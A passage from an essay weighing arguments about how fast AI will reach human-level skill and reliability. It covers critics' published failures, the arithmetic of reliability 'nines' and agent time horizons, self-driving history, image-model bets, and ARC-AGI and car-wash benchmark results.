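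This is a good reason not to infer too much from an AI's successes, but the same reasoning weakens inferences from its failures. If an Olympiad medal is weak evidence of how a model will handle a question about kiwis, so is a mistake about kiwis as evidence of how it will do at the Olympiad or at running a laboratory.

Mitchell's conclusion is milder than Marcus's. She leaves open whether AI systems have internal models of the world, but says that if they do, these "are not like ours". She also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem. In 2023 he had said that a network trained to predict text learns a model of the world. Both claims could be true, since a network might learn a lot about the world in a form that transfers badly to new situations. That would explain many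 of the mistakes Marcus collected, even if the networks have the part he says is missing.

### Aircraft and rockets

Kokotajlo compared human-level AI to the first aeroplane. Around 2020, Brooks used the history of flight to reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*.

In Brooks's version of the analogy, AI research from 1956 onwards was like the balloons, tethered kites and gliders that first got people into the air. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, was like the arrival of engines with enough power for their weight, which made powered flight possible. Brooks points out that aeroplanes transformed war within four decades, carried the mail and later expensive goods around the world, and gave rise to mass tourism. He expects AI to make comparable changes, including some that nobody can guess.

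Brooks also expects the technology to improve beyond recognition. Only a daredevil would have flown an aeroplane in 1910, and no modern engine works like those of 1903. He expects deep learning to look just as outdated one day, and another method to replace it. Most aircraft still carry a human pilot, and he thinks people will supervise AI for many decades too.

But he compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which no amount of improvement to aeroplanes will achieve. Someone will have to invent rockets, which share some technology with aeroplanes but work on different principles.

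Brooks also thinks we don't know how hard human-level intelligence will be to build, just as nobody two hundred years ago could have worked out whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon. He asks us to imagine a bigger Earth. If it had the same density and twice the diameter, its surface gravity would double. The speed needed to stay in orbit would also double, because it depends on the square root of gravity times radius. The ratio of a rocket's fuelled weight to its empty weight grows exponentially with the speed it has to reach, so if the ratio had to be 20 on our Earth, the same engines would need a ratio of 20 × 20, or 400, on the larger one. Brooks says that today's chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit from there.

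Brooks admits that he started with his beliefs and then looked for an analogy to fit them, though he still thinks it captures why he is uneasy about shorter forecasts. But someone who looks for an analogy will usually find one, so its existence is very little evidence that the belief is true. Kokotajlo and Brooks could agree on every date in the history of aviation and still disagree about AI, because Kokotajlo compares reaching human-level intelligence to the Wrights' flight at Kitty Hawk, while Brooks compares it to reaching the Moon.

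The analogy also leaves out the most important part of the argument, which is the reason the method can't reach the goal. An aeroplane can't fly to the Moon because its wings need air, and the air runs out. Brooks's essay doesn't identify a comparable limit for neural networks. The lack of a world model, which Marcus says is their flaw, would be one candidate if he could show that training can't produce one.

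A commenter replied that the Moon is a poor comparison because there is little between it and the Earth. Between present AI and human-level AI there should be many kinds of useful systems and partial minds, unless the mind depends on some magic ingredient that arrives all at once. The commenter preferred to compare AI with organic chemistry. People once thought that making the molecules of living things required a vital force, but chemists slowly learned to make more and more of them.

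Useful intermediate systems could also tempt people to keep extending a method that cannot reach the goal. They help if they are useful in building the final system. There is some reason to think this is true in AI, since a system that writes good software can help researchers build and test its replacement, even if the replacement works on entirely different principles.

### A limit on a method or a limit on AI

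Neither man has changed his mind much since. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus expected no AGI in 2026 or 2027 and noted that Sutskever and others had also begun to voice concerns. He also predicted that humanoid household robots would be "all demo and very little product".

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks wrote that language models produce something that sounds like an answer but needn't be accurate. He thinks more training won't necessarily help but "boxing things in" will, by which he means surrounding the model with other mechanisms that control what it says and does. He credits recent coding assistants with real progress of this kind. He also says that a model needs some added form of memory, and probably continuous updating, before it can follow a person's life from one day to the next. He is most pessimistic about robots. Later in 2026, in *House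 Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he reported no real visible progress in eight years on robots that physically help elderly people or carry a parcel from a van into a house.

Suppose that Marcus and Brooks are right about all of this. To conclude that AI itself will stay below human level, we would need two premises:

1. The present method can't reach human level.
2. Developers will keep to the present method.

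Failures support only the first premise, and both men reject the second. Marcus wants researchers to build hybrids. Brooks wrote in 2017 that human-level AI is "of course" possible in principle, although he wondered whether people are clever enough to build it. In 2026 he said that the cost of training and running today's networks gives companies a huge incentive to replace them.

The first premise also depends on what we mean by "the present method":

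| The method, as someone might describe it | A change that would go beyond it |
|---|---|
| Ever larger networks trained only to predict text | Training that rewards correct answers, or letting the model write and run programs |
| Neural networks with no symbolic part | A separate memory of facts and rules, as Marcus proposes |
| Any network built from the simple artificial neurons of 1960 | A new kind of artificial neuron, which Brooks expects researchers to look for |

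Developers have already made the changes in the first row. GPT-3's failures may well have exposed a limit on predicting text, but that limit doesn't automatically apply to a model that solves a sliding puzzle by writing a program. Brooks's predictions show how unclear the boundaries between methods are. In 2018 he predicted that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He once thought it might be a hybrid of networks and symbols, but he now counts language models as that next big thing, even though they are deep networks. In the Frisbee example, Brooks was right about the image labellers of 2017, and today's chatbots can answer his questions because developers built a different sort of system.

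The remaining disagreement is about how quickly a replacement will arrive. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks argued that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, and sometimes much longer. By his count, language models took sixty years. When a reader suggested that such cycles are getting shorter, he called this the mistake of thinking that "this time is different", but he gave no measurements to show that the pace hasn't changed. The ten to twenty years may also have started already, in which case the next replacement might be halfway through its development. Brooks himself said in 2018 that the next big thing would be something that already had published papers behind it, and the transformer paper had appeared the year before.

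Combining Marcus's 90% with Alexander's version of Lindy's Law shows how much the timing matters. Nine years after the transformer, the rule gives a 9/19 chance, or about 47%, that no equally important invention arrives in the next ten years. The chance that AI needs a new paradigm and still hasn't got one in 2036 is then 0.90 × 0.47, or about 43%. This estimate favors the optimists, because it assumes that the next big invention would supply whatever was missing. Brooks predicts that no clear successor to today's artificial neurons will have emerged by 2036. If AI needs such a successor and he is right, the figure returns to 90%.

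## The case that reliability improves more slowly than skill

Someone who doesn't think present methods are severely limited in what they can eventually achieve can still expect a long wait before AI does important work unsupervised. On this third view, the elephant that moved in the edited photograph is a sign that engineers have more work to do, but no reason to think they can't do it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for a broad version of this view in *AI as normal technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the world over decades. They expect AI to become far more advanced than it is now and don't claim that progress will stop there.

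### From a method to a dependable product

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of new methods, the development of products that use them, and the public's adoption of those products. Methods can improve very quickly when mistakes do little harm. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing against itself, where losing a game hurt nobody, and became better than any human within hours.

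Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, and the better data this produced improved the software again. This took more than two decades, because safety limited how much the driving could expand in each round. Narayanan and Kapoor call the result a "capability-reliability gap" and say it has also held back AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to do a job. Booking a trip is much less dangerous than driving, but mistakes still cost enough that nobody wants an agent to learn by making thousands of them with real customers.

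Some flaws in testing also show up only in use. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. In old records this revealed the answer, but a warning is only useful before the doctor has acted, so a higher score on the same test would not have helped.

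Even a dependable product takes time to spread. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit from it.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the thesis and extends it to AI that improves itself, on the grounds that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy a system rather than when a laboratory develops it. Better test results are therefore only weak evidence against the thesis, and checking it requires looking at what people trust AI to do.

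Forecasters who expect much faster change reply that a teenager learns to drive in hours. Perhaps self-driving took decades because the software needed so much data, and a system that learned as efficiently as a teenager, or carried over skills from a thousand earlier tasks, would take less time. They also note that people already ask chatbots medical questions without waiting for a hospital's approval.

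The medical example shows that advice can spread quickly because the person asking can ignore it, but it is less relevant to jobs where nobody checks the answer. The argument about teenagers is better, although it depends on closing the gap in data efficiency, which is still wide. It also overlooks that we let new drivers onto the road after a short test because we know a lot about how people who pass such tests go on to drive. We know much less about how a machine that passes one will behave elsewhere, which was Brooks's point about the Frisbee.

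### How small errors ruin long tasks

Part of the gap between doing a task once and doing it dependably is simple arithmetic. Suppose a task consists of n steps, a system completes each with probability p, the steps are independent, and one failure ruins everything. The chance of finishing is pⁿ. The system therefore finishes half of its attempts when n is ln(0.5) / ln(p), and the same formula works for other success rates:

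| Success on each step | Steps finished 50% of the time | Steps finished 80% of the time | Steps finished 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Engineers call 90% reliability one "nine", 99% two nines, 99.9% three, and so on. Each extra nine cuts errors tenfold and lets a system complete tasks about ten times longer. The difference between 99% and 99.9% is hardly noticeable on a single step, but it raises the number of steps a system has a 50% chance of completing without error from 69 to 693. A system that is right 99% of the time is therefore hard to trust with long tasks, but small improvements in its accuracy can still matter.

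The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's time horizons. He assumed that a model has a constant risk of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need, and found that this fits METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve. On this assumption, each model has a half-life: if it has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task, it has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

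On this model, the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon (ln(0.8) / ln(0.5)). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given how noisy the measurements were. Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon much further. A model that succeeds half the time at five-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 97 minutes, 99% at tasks of just over four minutes, and 99.9% at tasks of 26 seconds.

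Ord also calculated the wait between these standards. METR had found that horizons doubled every seven months, and at that pace they grow tenfold in about two years. AI would therefore reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after it reached 50%, and each further nine, such as from 99% to 99.9%, would take two more years. If horizons doubled every four months instead, each further nine would take about 13 months.

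The assumption that one failure ruins the whole task is too harsh, since people notice mistakes and go back to fix them. In METR's data, people succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. If their risk of failure had stayed constant throughout a task, they would have succeeded on only 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better than AI agents at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the figures may simply combine people of different ability.

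An agent that learned to check its work could complete much longer tasks without becoming more accurate on its first attempt at each step. If it makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps remain wrong, and it can complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

### Does the risk stay the same?

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption that the risk of failure stays constant during a task. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* uses a more flexible curve with a second number, k, which is 1 if the risk is constant and lower if the risk falls as the task goes on. The best estimate of k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

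A falling risk means that more of the failures come early, so models do better than the half-life predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. With k at 0.6, the model with the five-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 15 seconds, instead of four minutes. But METR's curve fits the data slightly better, and its estimates of the 99% horizon are about twenty times longer than those from the curve with k. Ord concludes that these horizons are "deeply uncertain". He was also puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, although its k looked similar to that of other models.

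Ruiqi Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that even the fall in risk may be an illusion. If half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half carry a 10% risk, the average risk starts at 5.5%. After half an hour, most attempts at the riskier tasks have failed, so about 95% of the attempts still running are at the safer tasks. The average risk has then fallen to about 1.5%, although neither kind of task has become safer.

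Zhao used repeated runs of the same task to separate the two explanations. In METR's public data, he found no model with clear evidence of a falling risk. For the five leading models in the older of two data releases, the results were evidence against even a constant risk, as one would expect if early mistakes made later ones more likely. But this finding depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and in the newer release the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao thinks settling the question will take experiments that observe the same task at several lengths. He lists Akshit Sinha and colleagues' *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* among the controlled experiments that directly study errors within a task.

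Repeated runs also show whether a model fails a task every time or only sometimes. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that, in 83% of cases, a model either passed every attempt at one of METR's tasks or failed every attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. So a model that fails half of all five-hour tasks can't do many of them and does many of the others reliably, rather than having an even chance at each one.

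This weakens the third position a little. A model that fails the same task every time needs more skill at that task. Retrying also doesn't help with such a task. If each attempt instead had an independent 50% chance of success, seven attempts would give a 99% chance of at least one right answer, which anyone able to recognise it could use.

There is still a gap, however. Zhao also cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's estimate that tasks must be about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon for a model to have an even chance of succeeding four times in a row.

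### Running the same job five times

METR designed its tasks to measure how much a model can do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests reliability itself, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and car safety. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and uses two sets of tasks. The first set is 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants, which involve such things as finding information on the web and working with files. The second set is from τ-bench and simulates customer service at an airline. It includes only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

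Each model tried each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools break with a probability of 20%. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. From all this they calculated twelve scores, grouped under four headings:

- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, each time.
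- Robustness: whether it copes with broken tools, altered formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety: how often it breaks the rules, and how much harm this does.

Accuracy rose a lot over these two years, while overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on GAIA. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when someone reworded a request. Newer models were better at matching their confidence to their average success, but they were not consistently better at telling which of their answers were wrong, and on GAIA some of the most recent ones were worse at it. An agent that can't tell which answers are wrong can't fix them or hand them to a person. The newest models did break the rules much less often, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common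 violation.

These results come from two sets of tasks, with one agent setup for each, and another AI model judged safety. The consistency score can also fall when a model improves. For a task with success rate p, the score is (2p − 1)², so five successes out of five score 1 and three out of five score 0.04. Five failures out of five also score 1, because the researchers wanted to keep reliability separate from accuracy. A model that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds three times in five therefore drops from 1 to 0.04.

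Flat consistency may therefore partly reflect models half learning tasks they previously could not do. This could also help explain why smaller models often scored as well as or better than larger ones, although Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to approach a task. The results for reworded instructions don't have this problem, because that score is the accuracy after rewording divided by the accuracy before.

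In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain how they might be wrong. Reliability was improving more slowly than accuracy, but if it kept improving in a straight line, it would reach 100% in three years. They don't expect that to happen, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They think unsupervised, high-stakes work needs reliability between 99.9% and 99.999%, and that agents based on language models aren't on track to reach it. The forecast of a long delay depends heavily on the assumption that each of these steps is about equally hard, which two years of data can't confirm. Naam's reading of OpenAI's research tasks, which shows slow growth at 80% success, is consistent with slow progress in reliability but covers only a few months at one company.

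How much this matters depends on who checks the work. A programmer can get a lot out of an assistant that is right 90% of the time because she reviews the code before using it, and Rabanser and colleagues think this is why coding assistants spread so widely despite their faults. The same success rate would be unacceptable in an agent that issued refunds on its own, so the delay they predict applies to using AI without a reviewer.

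### Self-driving cars

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the experience had left him very unimpressed by demonstrations. A truck from Carnegie Mellon University was driving itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014 a friend at Waymo, Google's self-driving project, took Karpathy around Palo Alto in a car that drove itself perfectly, and he thought the problem was nearly solved. More than a decade later he said self-driving was still nowhere near done.

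Karpathy describes progress in reliability as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". He guesses that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years. At that rate, going from 90% to 99.999%, which is four more nines, would take about seven to ten years.

The perfect ride was as uninformative as the single failures discussed earlier. Patel says that a human driver makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. A car that made one every 100 miles, 4,000 times as often, would still have a 90% chance of completing a ten-mile ride without a mistake. A car as good as a human would have nearly a 100% chance, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1.

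Proving that a car is good enough takes far longer. A car that made mistakes exactly as often as a human would have a 5% chance of driving 1.2 million miles without a mistake. Developers would therefore need their car to drive about that far without a mistake to be reasonably sure that it was better than a human, and ten times as far for a standard ten times higher. So if Karpathy is right that each extra nine of reliability takes the same work, developers must keep finding much faster ways to gather evidence, such as putting more cars on the road. His figures are a rough recollection of one project, and he offers no measurements to support the rule.

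Patel doubted that other kinds of AI would take as long as self-driving cars. Much of that time went into teaching cars to see and to respond sensibly to something unfamiliar, such as a person waving traffic down the wrong side of the road. Language and vision models already have some of that ability, so giving them a new job might be more like taking a working self-driving car to a new city. Running another copy of a model is also much cheaper than building another car.

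Karpathy agreed about the cost, and said that bits are "a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". He was less sure about the rest, because language models still have many gaps and make many mistakes. He also thinks serious software is more like driving than people assume, since one security hole can expose the personal data of millions of people. Patel added that even if a coding agent made only one mistake in the amount of work a person does in seven years, it works so fast that the mistake would come much sooner. Software is easy to copy, which helps developers test it but also spreads any remaining mistakes faster.

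By then Waymo's cars were carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Karpathy, who often rides in them, said there were few of them, they didn't cover the whole city and they weren't yet economical. He suspected that people in remote control centres were helping more than passengers realise, though he admitted he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. If he is right, driverless cars can also depend on human reviewers whom passengers don't see.

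The mistakes of early self-driving vehicles did not mean that no machine would ever drive through a city, but someone who took the ride in 2014 and expected to throw away their driving licence within a few years would have been wrong. The delay was long, but driving is close to the worst case, because errors can kill people and every test needs a road. The delay should be much shorter for a job done entirely on a computer, where a mistake is easy to spot and undo.

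The self-driving case is less useful for deciding whether a method has a low ceiling. Between the truck of 1986 and the car of 2014, AI researchers turned to neural networks, a change Karpathy calls a seismic shift. Self-driving cars improved over those decades partly because their builders could adopt the new method, so we can't infer from their history how many nines of reliability the old one would have reached.

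## What became of the failures that critics published

Alexander predicted that the specific mistakes people complained about would go away, and Marcus predicted that the general fault behind them would remain. Several people, including Marcus and Davis, have since tried the old questions on newer models. Marcus and Davis's results are especially useful when they contradict their own view.

### Nine sentences and six stories

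In June 2022 Alexander gave the latest version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had completed badly in Marcus's essay of January 2020. GPT-2 had completed one to say that a person from Mykonos would speak fluent Creole, and another to say that someone who drank hydrochloric acid by the bottle would probably get sick of it. GPT-3 completed the first with Greek and the second with a prediction of death. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander scored it between five and seven out of nine, depending on how strictly the answers were judged. He also tried a similar prompt alongside each of Marcus's, to check that OpenAI hadn't just added the published ones by hand.

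Alexander blamed some of the remaining mistakes on the wording. One prompt described leaving some keys in a pub and going home, and ended "My keys are now". The model continued with "in my purse", which he thought was reasonable, since people who say "now" usually mean the keys have moved. When he asked directly about keys left on a table in a bar, the model answered correctly.

The original GPT-3 had failed the next six questions. In one, you add a teaspoon of grape juice to your cranberry juice and drink it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." The newer version got four right. In another answer, it still had a lawyer wear a bathing suit to court, but it added that this wouldn't normally be appropriate, so Alexander gave it half a mark, for a total of 4.5. In 2023 someone gave GPT-4 all 15 questions, and it answered them all correctly.

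Marcus published Davis's objection that Alexander had tested only questions the old model got wrong and so couldn't detect backsliding. Testing only past failures can also make an unchanged model appear to improve greatly, because its answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model answers every question correctly half the time. If someone publishes 50 of its mistakes and the model is asked those questions again a year later, it will get about 25 of them right. When Davis ran the full set of questions from the 2020 article, he found fewer wild answers and some corrections, but also some backsliding, and a much smaller improvement overall than Alexander's six questions suggested.

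Luck is a poor explanation for GPT-4's score, because a model that answered each question correctly 80% of the time would get all 15 right only about 4% of the time. But some of the questions had been public for three years by then, so GPT-4 might have seen them or close copies in training, a problem called contamination. GPT-4 did just as well on a couple of reworded questions, which is slight evidence against contamination.

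### The picture bet

The bet between Alexander and Vitor was about compositionality, which means combining known parts correctly as instructed. The image models of 2022 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but they often put the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. The two men agreed on five scenes:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
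- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

Alexander would win if the best model available on 1 June 2025 could draw three of the five. It had ten attempts at each scene, and at least one of the ten had to be right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement. Astral Codex Ten has the pictures from each stage:

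| Date | Model | Scenes correct | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | OpenAI's DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Edwin Chen of Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

Alexander had declared victory in September 2022, claiming success on the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings of AI output, asked ten people to check the pictures. Nine accepted the best cat picture. The ten split evenly over whether a globe on the llama's rear counted as a bell on its tail, and none thought the farmer looked like a farmer. The company also asked people to guess the prompts from the pictures alone, and none of the published guesses mentioned lipstick on the fox. Alexander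 knew what the pictures were supposed to show, which probably made him a more generous judge.

The rules of the bet were lenient. A model that drew a scene correctly only 7% of the time would have about an even chance of getting it right at least once in ten attempts. GPT-4o did much better than required, drawing all five scenes correctly on the first try. A model with a 55% chance of success at each scene would do that only about one time in twenty. So GPT-4o had become fairly reliable at scenes of this kind, or at least at these five.

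Alexander took three years to win, instead of the few months he had first guessed. Prediction market users had also expected him to win sooner, giving him a 62% chance of winning by the end of 2023. At that point DALL-E 3 still couldn't put the bell on the llama's tail. Anyone who concluded then that the failure was permanent, because it had outlasted so many models, would have had to change their mind within 18 months.

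### The horse and the astronaut

In 2022 Google claimed that its Imagen model had a "deep level of language understanding". Marcus replied with a prompt that became famous, a horse riding an astronaut. Imagen could draw an astronaut riding a horse, but it got the reverse wrong in all four attempts. Marcus argued that a system that really understood the sentence could draw the unusual version as well as the usual one.

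In *Image generation*, Marcus tried again in June 2025 with Imagen 4, which again failed four times out of four. It also failed to draw a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch on her right wrist that shows 3:20. Image models tend to draw watches at 10:10, the usual time in watch advertisements. Marcus then asked ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey, choosing new words in case OpenAI had trained it on his old prompt. It drew a tree growing out of the monkey, and identified the mistake but still couldn't correct it.

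By April 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 had drawn a horse riding an astronaut who is riding a pelican that is riding a bicycle. A Twitter user requested the picture, and Willison (2026) published it. All four are in the right order, although the astronaut's toes are strangely flexible. This is one picture that someone chose to share, so we don't know how many attempts it took or how often the model would succeed. Still, a model that had only memorised a picture of a horse on an astronaut would have had difficulty adding the pelican and the bicycle.

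### Memorised answers and new mistakes

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but thought it was a stupid bet. Once a prompt is public, a company can add it to the training data or pay people to make similar examples, so a model's success on it is little evidence of how the model will handle the next one. Marcus also objected to Alexander's phrase about mastering image compositionality, since passing five prompts isn't mastery.

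Marcus asked GPT-4o for a picture of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In one attempt, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. Marcus found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, also found that GPT-4o had trouble following rules that applied to a whole request, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4o makes beautiful images but fails basic reasoning tests, UCLA study finds*.

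But Marcus also reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. That scene wasn't in the bet but is about as complicated as the ones that were, so the improvement extended beyond the five prompts, though not to his crowded stage scene.

Publishing a failure doesn't necessarily help the next model. The essays by Marcus and Alexander printed the models' wrong answers, so a model that copied what it had read would repeat the mistakes. Willison tests new models by asking them to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and he approves of a project that tries to sabotage this test by publishing false examples, including a bear on a snowboard captioned as a pelican on a bicycle. He adds that most of the pelicans he has published are bad enough to have the same effect. Training on a published test helps a model most when someone has supplied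 the right answers. The companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has.

Probably the most convincing retest of old image prompts comes from a critic, Davis (2025). *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* repeats 17 requests that he had given to ChatGPT eight months earlier. In both rounds, he allowed three attempts per request and explained what was wrong after each failure. ChatGPT failed 11 of the 17 in November 2024 and four in July 2025. The six requests that had worked in November worked again in July. ChatGPT had failed all three attempts at a rabbit with four ears in November, but it got the rabbit right on the first attempt in July. The pictures that were still wrong were mostly closer to what he wanted.

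ChatGPT's aeroplane with eagle's wings also had ordinary wings, and its bicycle without wheels had a faulty chain. Davis added one new prompt, for a bicycle with both pedals visible, and ChatGPT also failed it three times. We would expect ChatGPT to fail new prompts if it had learned only the old ones, but one new prompt is far too few to show that it had.

In 2025 Marcus predicted that people would still easily find failures like these at the end of 2027, and he blamed limits built into language models. He may well be right about the first part. In April 2026 someone on X sent him a bicycle diagram drawn by ChatGPT Images 2.0, and he found several wrong labels in it. He then asked the model for a tandem, and it drew the rear derailleur, the part that shifts the chain between gears, inside the wheel. In *ChatGPT's "powerful new image engine"*, Marcus admitted that the average human couldn't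 draw the tandem either, so it isn't a failure at a simple task. *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, by Keleher, gives a better example. Keleher asks every new image model for a spider missing its left front leg. Images 2.0 was the first to leave off a leg, but it left off the wrong one, and when he asked for a correction, it drew a spider with five legs. OpenAI has since released GPT Image 2.5, which might do better.

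However, finding failures in 2027 wouldn't show that Marcus is right about their cause. Alexander also expects people to keep finding them, so the result would be about equally likely under either view. It would be more informative for Marcus to repeat his hour of testing at the end of 2027, with tasks that a teenager could do, and count the failures.

### Puzzles that companies haven't seen

One way to avoid contamination is to keep the questions secret. The ARC Prize Foundation does this with a series of tests called ARC-AGI, in which the solver has to work out a rule it hasn't seen before. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change, and must apply the same change to a new grid.

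In July 2025 Marcus cited poor results on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, as further evidence that models hadn't mastered compositionality. Scores on that version rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. The models probably didn't memorise the answers, because ARC Prize doesn't publish the puzzles it uses for scoring, but companies may still have trained them on similar puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the series as an industry standard that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all report in public documents about their models, which gives each company a strong reason to do such training.

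ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, the third version of its benchmark, in March 2026. It puts the solver into an unfamiliar game without instructions, and the solver has to find out the rules and the goal by playing (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The best score at launch was 0.50%, which supports Marcus's complaint that progress on one kind of puzzle doesn't carry over to the next. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

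The same model also has a score of 99.9%, which newspapers and social media repeated without much explanation. The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test, passes it each new screen of the game, and controls how much of its earlier work it can still access. In the standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that Astra could reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 99.9% run cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the run in the standard harness.

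Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol got 7.8% in the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a large improvement. The 99.9% is the relevant score for judging whether any system built around Astra can play these games, since customers can let the model keep its reasoning.

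### Walk or drive?

Hidden puzzles still differ from the everyday mistakes that first made people doubt AI. In February 2026, for example, a Mastodon user named Kevin asked four chatbots whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. All four told him to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026).

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to each model ten times. Five models answered "drive" every time, and 33 never did. About 20% of all the answers were right. Most of the wrong answers recommended walking because 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. When the survey company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same choice, 71.5% chose to drive, which is much better than most of the models but worse than one might expect, perhaps because people clicked a button without much thought.

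Even a correct answer is hard to interpret, because a model that answers "drive" may have taken into account that the car has to be there, or may just be biased toward driving. To distinguish the two, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, changed one detail of the question so that the correct answer flips. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card should walk. They wrote 100 such pairs of questions and asked ten models each version seven times. In one pair, replacing a couch with a lamp changes the correct answer, because the couch is too heavy to carry.

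Their main measure is how often a model takes the more demanding option when it is necessary, minus how often it does so when it isn't. A model that always said drive would score zero. These are the results for four of the models and for the people who checked the questions, with the differences calculated before rounding:

| | Demanding option when necessary | Demanding option when unnecessary | Difference |
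|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
| People | 96% | 10% | 87 points |

Claude Opus 4.6 had answered "drive" in all ten of Wunderlich's trials. It also got these questions right whenever the hidden requirement applied, but partly because it was too cautious in general. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as people. The human score is somewhat inflated, though, because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which most of the human participants agreed.

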